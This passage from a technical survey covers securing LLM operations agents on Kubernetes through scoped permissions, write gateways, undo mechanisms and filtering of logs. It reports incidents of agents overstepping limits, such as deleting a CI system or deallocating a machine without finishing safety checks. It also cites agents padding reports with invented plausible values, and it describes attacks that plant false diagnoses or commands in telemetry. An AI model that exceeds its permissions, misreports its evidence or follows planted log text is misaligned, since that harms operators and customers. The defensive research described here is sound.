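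SPA's loss is larger and harder to remedy. With the rules on, the checker rejected about 53% of runs before they started, typically because the plan passed a tool's output to a sensitive tool as an argument. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying the amount shown on an invoice, work this way. The rules prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and lowered task success by 24 points. That trade-off would look better against a stronger attack, because SPA already resisted this one by fixing its plan before reading any outside data. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting separate trust requirements for each argument, and letting an explicit check raise the trust level of a single value.

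Diagnosis depends on a kind of information flow that SPA forbids. An agent that rolls back a deployment because of what the logs contain is acting on text that strangers can influence. Field-level labels would help by marking the previous image's identifier, which comes from the API server, as trusted and the application's error messages as untrusted. A rule could then let the logs prompt a rollback proposal but require the image identifier to come from the deployment's history.

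### When the task description is vague or poisoned

All these methods depend on information about the task. Shi and colleagues concede that an ambiguous request can produce a policy wider than necessary, and Noyan notes that a classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has tampered with the description it reads. This is a serious problem for operations agents because an alert, rather than a person, often starts them. The alert may quote text from a failing request, so an attacker who controls that text can influence the permissions before the agent takes its first step.

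To measure the effect of vagueness, Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the action itself to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In the two groups of more precise tasks, it succeeded in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases. A request such as "Find out why checkout is failing and fix it" leaves the action open in the same way as the to-do list.

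Progent did not show this pattern. For many of the vague tasks it derived a policy containing only read-only tools, so the policy did not allow an injected request to change something, however the attacker phrased it. Read-only access is a good default for operations too, but when the agent asks for more, someone has to decide whether the evidence or an attacker prompted the request.

A second reply is to take the task's limits from a source that the attacker cannot write to. In *Bounded Agents*, the person or system that starts the session declares its purpose in advance, and the model cannot alter it. For the checkout alert, the incident system could take the service and namespace from the monitoring rule that fired and ignore the message's free text. This prevents a poisoned log line from widening access, but the limits are too narrow if the cause lies in another team's service. That happens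 often enough that any such system needs a quick way to add a namespace.

The fixed role still limits the agent's permissions. Even an attacker who completely controls the description can't get the agent more permissions than it would have had without task-based permissions. Noyan tested an additional layer that forbids risky combinations of permissions whatever the task. With the classifier bypassed, it removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the permissions that three departments' roles allowed, but it also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Surapani and colleagues would rather authorize each action when the agent attempts it than rely on trust granted at the start, which makes a bad description matter less.

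### From office tasks to production systems

None of the measurements above comes from live infrastructure. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, messaging and office work, Noyan's requests come from a fictional company, and Iyer and Babu's tools handle calendars, email and files. AutoDojo also includes a GitHub suite, which is closer to an engineer's work but still different from repairing a failing service.

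The mechanisms should carry over to operations agents, because a rule that compares a namespace with a list works the same way whatever the agent is doing, but the percentages probably won't. Office tools take a few well-defined arguments, such as a payee and an amount. An operations agent often writes whole shell commands or SQL queries, and a pattern meant to separate safe queries from harmful ones is much easier to evade than a check on a payee or an amount. Progent's AgentDojo runs also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task. For an agent whose reads include customer records, deciding which reads are non-sensitive would be much of the work.

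Infrastructure has one advantage because servers already enforce the boundaries that operators set with namespaces, accounts and database permissions. The benchmarks also count only attacks by outsiders, so they leave out mistakes that a narrow permission would contain, such as an agent restarting the wrong team's service.

An operator can use the company's own records to get a more useful estimate of how often narrow permissions would block necessary requests. Kubernetes can log every request to the API server, so the operator can check the requests engineers made during past incidents against a proposed policy and count the necessary ones it would have refused.

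## The case for a write gateway: changes only through fixed, checked actions

To roll back the checkout service directly, an agent needs permission to patch the service's deployment, which allows far more than a rollback. A write gateway holds that permission so the agent doesn't have to. The agent can request any change, such as returning checkout to its previous image. The gateway, an ordinary program with fixed rules, makes the change with its own credential only if the request is on its list of allowed actions and safe at that moment.

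The idea is older than LLM agents. At SREcon, Schulman and Perot (2018) presented a service that checked proposed changes against a set of constraints. A caller specified what the change would affect and what it was meant to do, and the service returned yes or no with a reason. One rule blocked changes that could affect Google Web Search if its on-call engineer had recently received an alert. Another blocked network switch upgrades if recent upgrades had broken some switches. This works if the caller respects a "no", but an LLM agent might go ahead anyway, so newer gateways make the approved changes themselves.

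### Google's Actuation Agent

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the Actuation Agent, or Actus, the gateway that Google places between production and AI Operator, the agent that investigates alerts and chooses a fix. Although Actus is called an agent, its safety boundaries are deterministic. It handles each change in three phases.

In the planning phase, Actus gives the agent a filtered list of available actions, such as diverting traffic or adding capacity. The agent picks one and submits a request. Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan, so the agent never writes the script that runs.

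In the checking phase, Actus performs a dry run and confirms that the action addresses an open incident. It also looks for other actions in progress, because two sensible repairs can together cause an outage, for example if two agents each divert traffic away from a different site. Before traffic leaves a site, the gateway verifies that enough capacity remains elsewhere and applies a global rate limit, whether an agent or a person made the request. If the risk looks high, Actus sends the plan to an engineer for approval.

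Google requires every system that agents may change to offer a dry run. In Kubernetes, a server-side dry run runs a request through the API server's usual checks without saving it. For the checkout rollback, this would catch a misspelled field or a policy violation. It would not show whether the old image still works with the database, because no pod starts.

In the third phase, Actus polls the infrastructure to see whether the action worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. One button can do this because all the agents' changes go through the same program. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how many bad plans Actus refused or let through.

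### ARBITER's typed actions

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a similar gateway for Kubernetes that is open to inspection. When a service misses a performance target, such as completing 99% of requests within 300 milliseconds, a controller gathers the symptom, the slowest request path, resource use and recent changes into a compact record. A planner, which can be a set of rules or an LLM, reads the record and returns exactly one action in a fixed format. Neither kind of planner has permission to change the cluster.

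With invented values, a proposal for the checkout rollback could look like this:

```json
{
  "action_type": "rollback_canary",
  "target": "Deployment/checkout",
  "preconditions": ["image changed shortly before the errors"],
  "expected_effect": "payment errors fall to their earlier level",
  "confidence": 0.96,
  "rollout_scope": "this deployment only",
  "safety_budget": {"replicas": 0, "cpu": 0, "memory_mib": 0, "evictions": 0},
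  "observation_window": "5m",
  "rollback_trigger": "pods stop being ready"
}
```

The format has no field for a command. The safety budget states how much the action may change, and the gateway compares it with a cap. ARBITER implements four actions:

| Action | Effect | Cap | Automatic restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scale_out` | Adds a copy of the pod | One extra copy | Yes |
| `resize_cpu` | Raises the processor allowance | 0.1 of a core | Yes |
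| `deschedule_one` | Evicts a pod so that it can restart on another machine | One eviction | No |
| `rollback_canary` | Returns a deployment to its earlier image | No added capacity | No |

The caps apply to one plan at a time, so a series of permitted plans could still add up to a large change. ARBITER does limit how many plans run at once, and it checks the namespace's resource quota before adding capacity.

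### The checkout rollback through the gateway

ARBITER's sequence has six steps, and the rollback would go through them as follows:

1. **Validate.** The gateway checks the format, confirms that `rollback_canary` is a permitted action and that the operator has not put `checkout` on the list of forbidden targets, and compares the budget with the cap. If the stated confidence is below a threshold, 0.95 in the deployed version, the plan needs a person's approval.
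2. **Check the context.** Just before execution, the gateway looks at the current state of the cluster. It checks any maintenance window and counts the other plans in progress. For an eviction, it would also check the PodDisruptionBudget, the Kubernetes object that limits how many of a service's pods may be down at once.
3. **Save the prior state.** The gateway stores the settings it is about to change.
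4. **Patch.** Using its own account, the gateway changes the image of the named deployment and nothing else. It takes the old image from its own record of the recent change.
5. **Observe.** The gateway watches the pods for the length of the observation window.
6. **Restore.** If the rollback trigger fires, the gateway puts the saved settings back.

Step 4 avoids a problem with Kubernetes' own rollback, which returns to the previous revision by default. If someone edited another setting after deploying the bad image, the previous revision contains the bad image too.

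ARBITER implements steps 5 and 6 only for `scale_out` and `resize_cpu`. After an image rollback, it records success and stops monitoring. For `scale_out` and `resize_cpu`, it monitors only whether the pods report that they are ready, and a checkout pod can be ready while failing every payment. A gateway for this service should monitor the rate of failed payments.

ARBITER's rules might not propose this rollback, because they look for an image change within 240 seconds of the symptom. If a connection leak took five minutes to cause errors, the image change would fall outside that window. A wider window would catch it, but the rules would also wrongly link more unrelated deployments to the failure.

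### How ARBITER performed

Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested the controller on a four-machine cluster running a benchmark application of about 25 services. In the main test they deployed two versions of a bad image, one that wasted processor time and one that was only slow, and ran each five times. ARBITER chose the correct rollback in all ten runs, about 80 seconds after the fault began. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which adds pods when processor use is high, responded to the first version by running five copies of the bad image. It did nothing about the second, and the service handled only 183 of the 400 requests sent each second.

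The rule-based planner made all ten of those decisions, so they show that a narrow rule works on the fault its designers had in mind. To test LLMs, Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed the ten saved records to three Claude models, and every model chose the same rollback and image each time. In another record, a busy neighbouring program was starving the service of processor time. The rules would have raised the service's allowance, but all three models made the better choice of evicting a pod. This evidence is weakened because the researchers had written the decisive field into that record by hand, and the models chose eviction only after the researchers corrected a prompt that had left it out of its description of the actions.

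Across all the replays, the validator allowed 77 of 78 recorded proposals and refused one that asked for three extra copies. A pass means only that an action is permitted. The 78 include answers to earlier versions of the prompt, so some of the allowed proposals must have been poor choices for the fault. The validator also rejected all 11 adversarial inputs, such as a request to delete a namespace, a request for 99 copies, and malformed text. Those inputs were obviously invalid, and a valid rollback aimed at a healthy service would be a harder test.

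In all the live runs, plans had to wait for approval, and the test program approved every plan that passed the validator. The results therefore don't show what careful reviewers would have caught, or how ARBITER would perform with no approval step.

Evidence of this kind is generally scarce. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work published up to August 2026 and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations or execute repairs. It also cautions that a checking method's good record in conventional operations doesn't prove that an LLM agent has used it successfully.

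### STRATUS: try, measure and undo

ARBITER limits what an agent can request, while *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) allows a wider range of commands and relies on reversing the ones that fail. *STRATUS* divides the work among four agents, of which two only read, one carries out repairs and one undoes them.

Their safety rule, transactional no-regression, requires a number for how badly the system is doing. For a state *s*, the severity is

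*µ*(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

where *A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of broken service commitments, *L* the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity. The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands:

1. STRATUS records the state before the first command, *s*_pre.
2. The agent runs its commands, which leave the system in the state *s*_post.
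3. If *µ*(*s*_post) ≤ *µ*(*s*_pre), STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes all of them and returns to *s*_pre.

The rule guarantees that after any transaction the severity is no higher than it was when the incident began. This follows by induction, because reading changes nothing, a kept transaction cannot raise the severity, and an undone one returns it to its previous value. The guarantee assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly.

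In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent tries a bad image and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the attempt and the severity returns to 15. The intermediate values, which they call hidden, are hidden only from the other agents. Customers experience a severity of 30 for as long as it lasts, and the cap of 20 commands does not limit that time. The severity measure also misses damage that sets off no alert. Deleting a backup would leave *µ* unchanged, so the third step would keep the deletion.

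A second rule is meant to catch such cases. STRATUS refuses a command that it cannot undo, or replaces it with one that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. For permitted changes, it saves each object's earlier state on a stack, and it undoes a transaction by reversing the newest change first. Kubernetes suits this method because operators describe the state they want and Kubernetes moves the system towards it, so restoring the old description is usually enough.

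The researchers measured the effect of undoing on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retries, without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless the agent could start again from the original state, because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The effect was large, but the test covered only 13 problems. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model that finds the right repair on its first attempt would gain less from undoing failed repairs.

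A second benchmark, ITBench, gives weaker support. STRATUS solved 9 of its 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of faults that disappeared when a pod restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting.

### Changes by pull request

Many teams already use GitOps, in which they keep a description of their production systems in Git and a program such as Argo CD or Flux compares the cluster with the repository and applies any merged changes. The agent can then propose a repair as a pull request for others to review. A person merges it, and only Argo CD or Flux needs a credential to change the cluster.

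The company Helix switched to this design after giving an agent direct `kubectl` access. Helix's *AI agent deleted our CI system* compares the agent's new permissions to those of an engineer in their first week, who may open a pull request but has no production credentials. The agent can create a branch but cannot push to the main branch or run commands on the cluster.

Opening a pull request also requires a credential, and GitHub keeps that away from the agent too. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent runs in a job with a read-only token and records the operations it is requesting in a file. A second job, which has write permission but no direct contact with the agent, downloads the file, checks it and calls GitHub. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the second job turns the agent's edits into a patch, applies it to a new branch based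 on the latest code, and opens the pull request.

By default, the job accepts one new pull request per run, with at most 100 files and about a megabyte of changes. It opens the request as a draft, and the agent cannot override this. It refuses patches to certain files, including software dependency lists, agent instructions, and anything in the folder that holds GitHub's automated workflows. Unless an operator sets it up, these pull requests do not trigger automated tests, which makes them harder to review.

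For the checkout failure, the pull request would show the reviewer a single changed line, the image name. However, payments would keep failing until a person read and merged the change and Argo CD applied it.

A direct patch is faster but may not last in a GitOps cluster. If an operator has turned on Argo CD's automatic correction, Argo CD will reinstall the bad image because the cluster no longer matches Git. A gateway in such a cluster should roll back in Git or pause automatic correction before patching.

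Teams may also keep the agent's own settings in Git. In CNCF's walkthrough *Building a cluster aware AI agent with Kubernetes Argo CD and GitOps* (2026), the agent's prompts, choice of model and Kubernetes permissions are stored in Git, and Argo CD applies them. This gives a clear history of how the agent has changed, but a careless merge could widen its permissions. Those files belong in a repository where the agent cannot propose changes.

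### Failures that are not on the list

A fixed list of actions will not cover every failure, but Google argues that stopping the harm requires far less variety than repairing the cause. In *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) say that Google's engineers work from a closed set of standard responses, such as diverting traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity, and often apply one before they know what went wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly note that moving work from a faulty machine to a healthy one restores service whatever the fault was.

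The outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas simulate also shows the limits of this reply. The agent recommends a restart, which fails. It then finds a mistake in a recent configuration change and drafts a correction, which the engineer has to review before it goes out through the normal release process. So a team can use the gateway for common responses and pull requests for everything else, accepting that those will be slower.

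Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that as AI tools increase the number of changes, the standard response of rolling back to the last good version may also remove dozens of unrelated changes, including security fixes. They recommend switches that turn off a single feature, and small, automatically written corrections. A gateway can offer the switches as fixed actions, but not the corrections, because each one is new code.

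In the checkout example, the rollback stops new failures but leaves several hundred orders stuck halfway through payment. No general action repairs those orders, so an engineer would have to write or review a script.

### The right action on the wrong target

A permitted action can still be a mistake, as when the Azure agent deallocated a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. Microsoft concluded from this that no policy can classify such commands by their text alone. The same restart may be routine on a spare test machine and catastrophic on one that other services depend on, and the risk also depends on how good the evidence is. Microsoft's engineers are building a separate guard that scores the operation, the target and the evidence, but they call this the least settled part of their design.

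A gateway can already limit the agent's choice of targets. In GitHub's system, an operation normally applies to the issue or pull request that started the run, and the agent can name a different one only if the operator has allowed it. ARBITER has a narrower check. The test program rejects an LLM's proposal to add capacity to the service at the front if the request traces show that the delay comes from a service further down the chain.

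The gateway can also collect the evidence itself. For the virtual machine, it could run the five checks and refuse the deallocation if any result was missing, so the agent could not substitute its memory of a similar case. For checkout, it could confirm with the API server that the image changed before the errors began. The gateway also needs to check timing. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that a rollback that is normally safe may be unsafe while the service is receiving a new configuration.

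These measures don't help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. GitHub notes the remaining risk that an agent may produce something that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is wrong for the situation.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Undoing works on settings, but much less well on anything that has left the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's record of a task, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the world, which may be impossible to reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts these effects into three classes. Some actions are fully reversible, such as clearing a draft. Others can only be compensated for, as when a second message corrects a mistaken one. The rest are irreversible, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement.

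The checkout rollback restores only the program. If the new version changed the structure of the orders database, the old version may be unable to read it. Payments that failed in the meantime remain failed, and emails telling customers so have already gone out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRATUS cannot perfectly undo every change, particularly changes to an application's own data or in outside services.

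Restoring an agent to an earlier point can itself cause damage. If an agent refunds a customer, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the refund, it may well issue the refund again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several systems that address this by logging which outside effects have already happened. One of them also stores a compensating action for each remote change, which helps only if such an action exists and succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to undo payments or deletions was rarer still.

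It is best to keep such actions off the list. Microsoft blocks its agent from deleting anything. If a team needs its agent to delete data, the gateway can move the data to a backup instead, as STRATUS does, and a person can empty the backup later. Sending money or messages has no equivalent safeguard, so those actions need a low limit and a person's approval.

### Other routes to the same change

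The gateway protects production only if the agent cannot change production any other way, such as through the built-in tools in Kodathala's test. A new route can also appear after the security review. Microsoft reports that an external tool server could expand what it offered without notice after the team had approved it, and that the Model Context Protocol had no way to detect this.

The remedy is to give the gateway's account permission to change production and withhold that permission from everything else the agent can use. In the checkout namespace, `ops-agent` would keep its read-only role, and only the gateway could patch the deployment. An operator can then check the API server's audit log for changes by any other account. Emergency changes by engineers will also appear there, and each should have an explanation.

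A write gateway concentrates a lot of power in one program, and a mistake in its rules affects every agent that uses it. Schulman and Perot raised this problem about their own constraint service in 2018. Their precautions were automated tests of its configuration, internal sanity checks, and a big red button.

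## Can read-only access still do harm?

CNCF's walkthrough calls the worst-case behaviour of a read-only agent "bounded", because the API server refuses every change the agent attempts. Tyk accepts this in its reply but argues that read-only access "reduces one class of risk, but it preserves another". The two positions are compatible, because CNCF's bound limits what the agent's account can change but not what the agent learns or what people do on its advice.

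### Secrets in ordinary records

CNCF's agent can read ConfigMaps, the Kubernetes objects that store settings, in every namespace, and teams sometimes put passwords in them. The `checkout-investigator` role does not grant access to ConfigMaps or Secrets, but it could still expose a password because permission to read pods includes their full specifications. These show any password a team wrote directly into an environment variable, but only the Secret's name and key if the variable refers to a Secret.

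The role also covers old ReplicaSets, which keep earlier versions of the specification. A password that a team has moved into a Secret may still be readable in those versions, so the team should also replace the password.

Logs are harder to clean up because applications print sensitive data by accident. Tyk cites the Secrets Store CSI driver, which supplies secrets to pods and, in some versions, wrote service account tokens to its logs. An agent that read such a log would hold a working credential that was not subject to the limits on the agent's own account and might allow it to make changes.

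Read-only access can also expose what the agent reads to people who shouldn't see it. CNCF runs a small model inside the cluster, so no records reach an outside provider, but it concedes that such a model is less capable than the large hosted ones. Running the model locally also doesn't control who sees the records. The walkthrough's chat page shows exactly what the agent read. This helps an engineer check the answer, but it also shows log lines to anyone who can open the page, including people without Kubernetes permission to read those logs.

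Tyk gives examples of secrets in logs but no example of a read-only agent leaking one. The closest case is the customer's credential that Microsoft's agent memorized. Tyk also concedes that a helper limited to reading pod status in one namespace is far less risky than an agent that reads every log in the cluster and sends the text to a hosted model.

### Why removal has to come before the model

Once a secret enters the prompt, it normally goes back to the model with every later call. If the tenth of 200 calls returns a password, the password could be in 190 further requests. The agent may also pass it to a helper agent, quote it in a report or save it to memory. A filter on the final answer checks only one of these copies, and it may miss a password the model has reformatted.

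An instruction not to use the secret doesn't solve this. When Microsoft's agent wrote itself such a note, the value had already spread. The note may also be lost when the agent's software consolidates its memory by merging old notes into shorter ones. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had put on using it, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with how much authority it carried stopped the unauthorized actions that followed. The study concerned authority, not secrets, but "never use this password" is the same kind of limit.

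In August 2026, Microsoft was piloting its filter for tool output under the rule "Raw secrets never enter the model." In its account, Microsoft gives no detection rate and claims protection only for secrets that the filter recognizes. A password that someone made up or a customer's address has no fixed format, so the filter may miss it.

Removing values can also hide the fault. If two services fail to connect because they have different passwords, an agent that sees `[REMOVED]` twice can't tell that they differ. A filter could instead give each distinct password a consistent label, such as `password-1` or `password-2`, so the agent could see the mismatch without seeing either password. Shah and Kathrotia describe a related method, used in a system called FIDES, which replaces sensitive tool output with a variable and tracks its confidentiality as the agent passes it on.

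Operators can reduce how much the filter has to catch. The query tool for the orders database could return only counts by payment status, which is all the checkout investigation needs. The logging system could drop known personal fields before it stores them.

### False evidence in the logs

Outsiders can write to an application's telemetry (its logs, metrics and traces of requests between services) without breaking in. For example, when a request fails, the application often logs part of what the sender typed. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., USENIX Security, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use this to control an operations agent's diagnosis.

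The attack plants a plausible but false explanation of an error, together with a harmful "fix", instead of giving the agent orders. An automated tool explores the application's public pages, sends requests that cause errors, and relies on the application to log the planted text. The attacker needs no account on the internal systems and no knowledge of the agent.

The researchers tested three applications from the AIOpsLab benchmark with two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times on fresh machines, for 180 trials in total. An alert started the agent when the application returned more than 100 errors in a minute, and the attack's own requests could trigger it. The attack succeeded if the agent's recommended fix matched the attacker's. A separate model, o4-mini, judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the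 20 cases they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials:

| Part of the setup | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful fix | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, add a malicious software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

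ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash also supervises the workflow and learns from past failures. That extra supervision made little difference, and the application mattered more. In the hotel service, outsiders could write only to the traces, which recorded web addresses, and encoding those addresses garbled the planted text.

In the same setting, the researchers replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injection phrases. None of them worked on GPT-4o, and the agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs. Filters that look for injected instructions mostly missed the false explanations, which contain no suspicious instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel caught 15%.

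The rate in practice will probably differ for two reasons. First, neither model is current, and GPT-4.1 resisted better than the older GPT-4o. Second, the applications had no real fault, so the agent had no true explanation to weigh against the planted one. In a real outage, it might follow the genuine evidence instead. But an attacker can also do what the researchers did and create an alert when nothing is wrong.

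*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs that contained planted commands. When the agent was set up to carry out repairs, models ran the command exactly as written in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Telling the models not to execute fixes lowered the rate to 0% for most of them, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials. The large cloud companies' guardrail services detected the planted text on its own but mostly missed it inside logs.

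A read-only credential would block many of those commands, and the newest model in the test ignored them anyway. That result is reassuring about planted commands, but it is little evidence that models will reject planted explanations. GPT-4o also rejected the obvious injections but accepted 96% of the false diagnoses.

### How a false diagnosis causes a change

The 90% figure measures what the agents recommended. Read-only permissions would not have lowered it, because the API server cannot block a recommendation. The harm comes when an engineer applies the fix or the agent's report goes to a second agent with permission to make changes.

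The agents also made the false reports more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the planted explanation. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) raises the same concern about agents that investigate intrusions. An analyst may accept a false finding because the system's other findings are well supported. The paper adds that a model asked to complete a ten-field report with evidence for only six fields will fill in all ten with plausible values.

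Independent checking is the simplest remedy. While the model works, Frey examines pods, logs and dashboards as before and compares the results. This loses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and an engineer who reads the same planted log line may be misled too. Checking helps more if the engineer or the second agent uses data that outsiders cannot write, such as the API server's record of when an image changed.

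A write gateway would stop most of the harmful fixes in the test, because adding a software source is not on its list of allowed actions. Rollbacks are on the list. The attacker could not choose the version, but an unnecessary rollback could undo a recent security fix, so the gateway or the engineer should check for such a fix before approving the rollback.

### Hiding outsiders' text from the agent

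Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes text written by outsiders before the agent reads the telemetry. It prepares for this before the agent goes into service:

1. A program sends requests to the application with a unique marker in every field that a user can fill in.
2. It searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that outsiders can write to.
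3. A language model drafts a template for each kind of record, and the template identifies the untrusted fields. The program tests each template and asks for a new draft if it fails.

When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each record to a template and replaces the untrusted fields with labels such as `User#12`. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. The original records stay in the logging system for engineers.

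The researchers repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. To measure how the defence affected performance when there was no attack, they ran a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 benchmark tasks. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

The difference of one run could easily be chance, but the tasks were a favourable test for AIOpsShield because they covered two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, that don't depend on what customers type. If the checkout service crashed only on postcodes containing a space, AIOpsShield would hide the postcode, and the agent would have to ask a person to look at the original record.

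The defence also depends on finding every field that outsiders can write to. It needed 132 templates for the online shop alone. A new page can add a field that none of them covers, so a team would have to repeat the preparation after each release that changes the logs. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking the templates by hand. They argue that defenders have the advantage because attackers usually can't read the application's source code.

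Manivannan and Alharthi propose a milder defense than AIOpsShield's for cloud audit logs, which record file names and browser descriptions exactly as the client sent them. They would keep these fields but shorten them, mark them as data, and prevent the program that links related events from using them raw. This preserves more evidence, but the model still reads the attacker's words. Their prototype does not implement most of these measures, so there are no results to compare with AIOpsShield's.

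### Read permissions that allow more than reading

Some Kubernetes permissions look read-only but let the holder do much more, because RBAC checks the form of a request, which may not match its effect.

The best-known harmful read-only permission is `list` on Secrets, which returns their contents as well as their names. The Kubernetes documentation warns that `watch` also exposes the contents, and RBAC has no permission for reading only the names. If an agent needs to check whether a Secret exists, the operator can provide a fixed tool that runs under another account and returns only the name and date.

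The other case is `nodes/proxy`, the broad permission for the kubelet. In January 2026, the Kubernetes project strengthened its warning to state that `get` on this resource "is not a read-only permission". Dozens of widely used installation packages carried this risk in their default settings, according to the project's April announcement.

Until recently, an operator had little choice, because the kubelet used the one broad permission for much of what monitoring tools needed to read. Kubernetes introduced narrower checks as an option in version 1.32, turned them on by default in 1.33 and made them permanent in 1.36. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* lists the separate permissions, which let an operator match each one to a question the agent has to answer:

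| What the agent needs to know | Permission |
|---|---|
| Whether the machine is short of memory or disk space | `nodes/stats` or `nodes/metrics` |
| Which pods the machine is running | `nodes/pods` |
| Whether the kubelet is healthy | `nodes/healthz` |
| How the kubelet is configured | `nodes/configz` |
| What the machine's own logs contain | `nodes/log` |

The last of these exposes the most data, and an agent rarely needs it at the start of an investigation.

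The kubelet still accepts `nodes/proxy` from existing tools, so an operator has to remove the old grants as well as add the new ones. A policy in the cluster can then reject any new role that includes `nodes/proxy`. This is the easiest problem with read-only access to fix, because the server enforces the correction and the agent loses no information.

### Diagnostic queries on a failing system

Reading also uses resources, and an agent investigates when a system has the least to spare. In the checkout example, the faulty version never releases its database connections. If the agent opens ten more to run queries in parallel, it takes connections that customers' payments need. A query that scans the whole orders table could slow the database further, and the agent might mistake the slowdown for a symptom of the original fault.

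The evidence for this risk is weaker than for the others because it comes from how databases behave under load, not from reported incidents involving agents. Still, the risk is plausible because agents can make many calls and run them in parallel, and the limits take little effort to set.

A read replica is the best protection for a database, but it isn't completely separate from the main server. In PostgreSQL, a long query on a replica can delay the arrival of new data, or the replica may cancel the query to catch up. An operator can configure the replica so that the main server keeps old rows until the query finishes, but the main server's tables then grow.

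Two settings limit the agent's login:

```sql
ALTER ROLE ops_agent CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
ALTER ROLE ops_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The first line allows two connections at a time, and PostgreSQL enforces that limit. The second cancels any statement that runs for more than five seconds, but a client can change this setting, as it can the read-only default. A credential broker that checks the SQL can refuse such a change. If the broker creates a new login for every call, the per-login limit doesn't cap the total number of connections, so the broker has to count them itself.

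The Kubernetes API server can put the agent's requests in a separate queue with a small share of its capacity, so they don't delay requests that keep the cluster running. Using `watch` instead of repeated `list` calls also reduces the load, but Tyk points out that `watch` gives the agent a continuous stream of changes. An agent investigating one incident usually needs only a few `list` calls.

The harness can also set a budget for the whole investigation. Bilal and colleagues propose an execution budget for each level of autonomy, including read-only agents, but they present the scheme as their own synthesis and have not tested it. Limiting the time range of each query also reduces load. Manivannan and Alharthi restricted an agent to the events around one alert to limit cost and irrelevant evidence, and it fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions. They did not compare it with an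 unrestricted agent.

In Pasquini and colleagues' test, an outsider could start an investigation by causing 100 errors in a minute. An attacker could use this to make the agent add load, so an operator should allow only one investigation of a service at a time.

### What would settle the dispute

Neither side has published how often read-only agents leak data or mislead people, and those rates would determine how much caution the agents need. Bilal and colleagues find that evidence is strongest for agents that read and diagnose, but that finding concerns how well the agents do the work. Google reports how much time its tools save during incidents but not how often engineers followed a wrong suggestion.

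An operator could measure disclosure by searching the saved prompts, memories and answers from every investigation and reporting the share that contained a secret or personal data. Automatic searches miss some secrets, so the operator could also plant fake credentials in the logs and set an alert for any attempt to use them. The operator should count secrets that reached only the model separately from those that reached a person with no right to see them.

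To measure harm from misled diagnoses, the operator could compare the agent's first report with the cause engineers later established, and record whether anyone acted on a wrong report. To cover attacks, authorized testers could plant false explanations during exercises on both healthy and faulty systems. Engineers working without an agent should do the same exercises, because people can also draw wrong conclusions from logs, and only the difference between the two groups can be attributed to using the agent.

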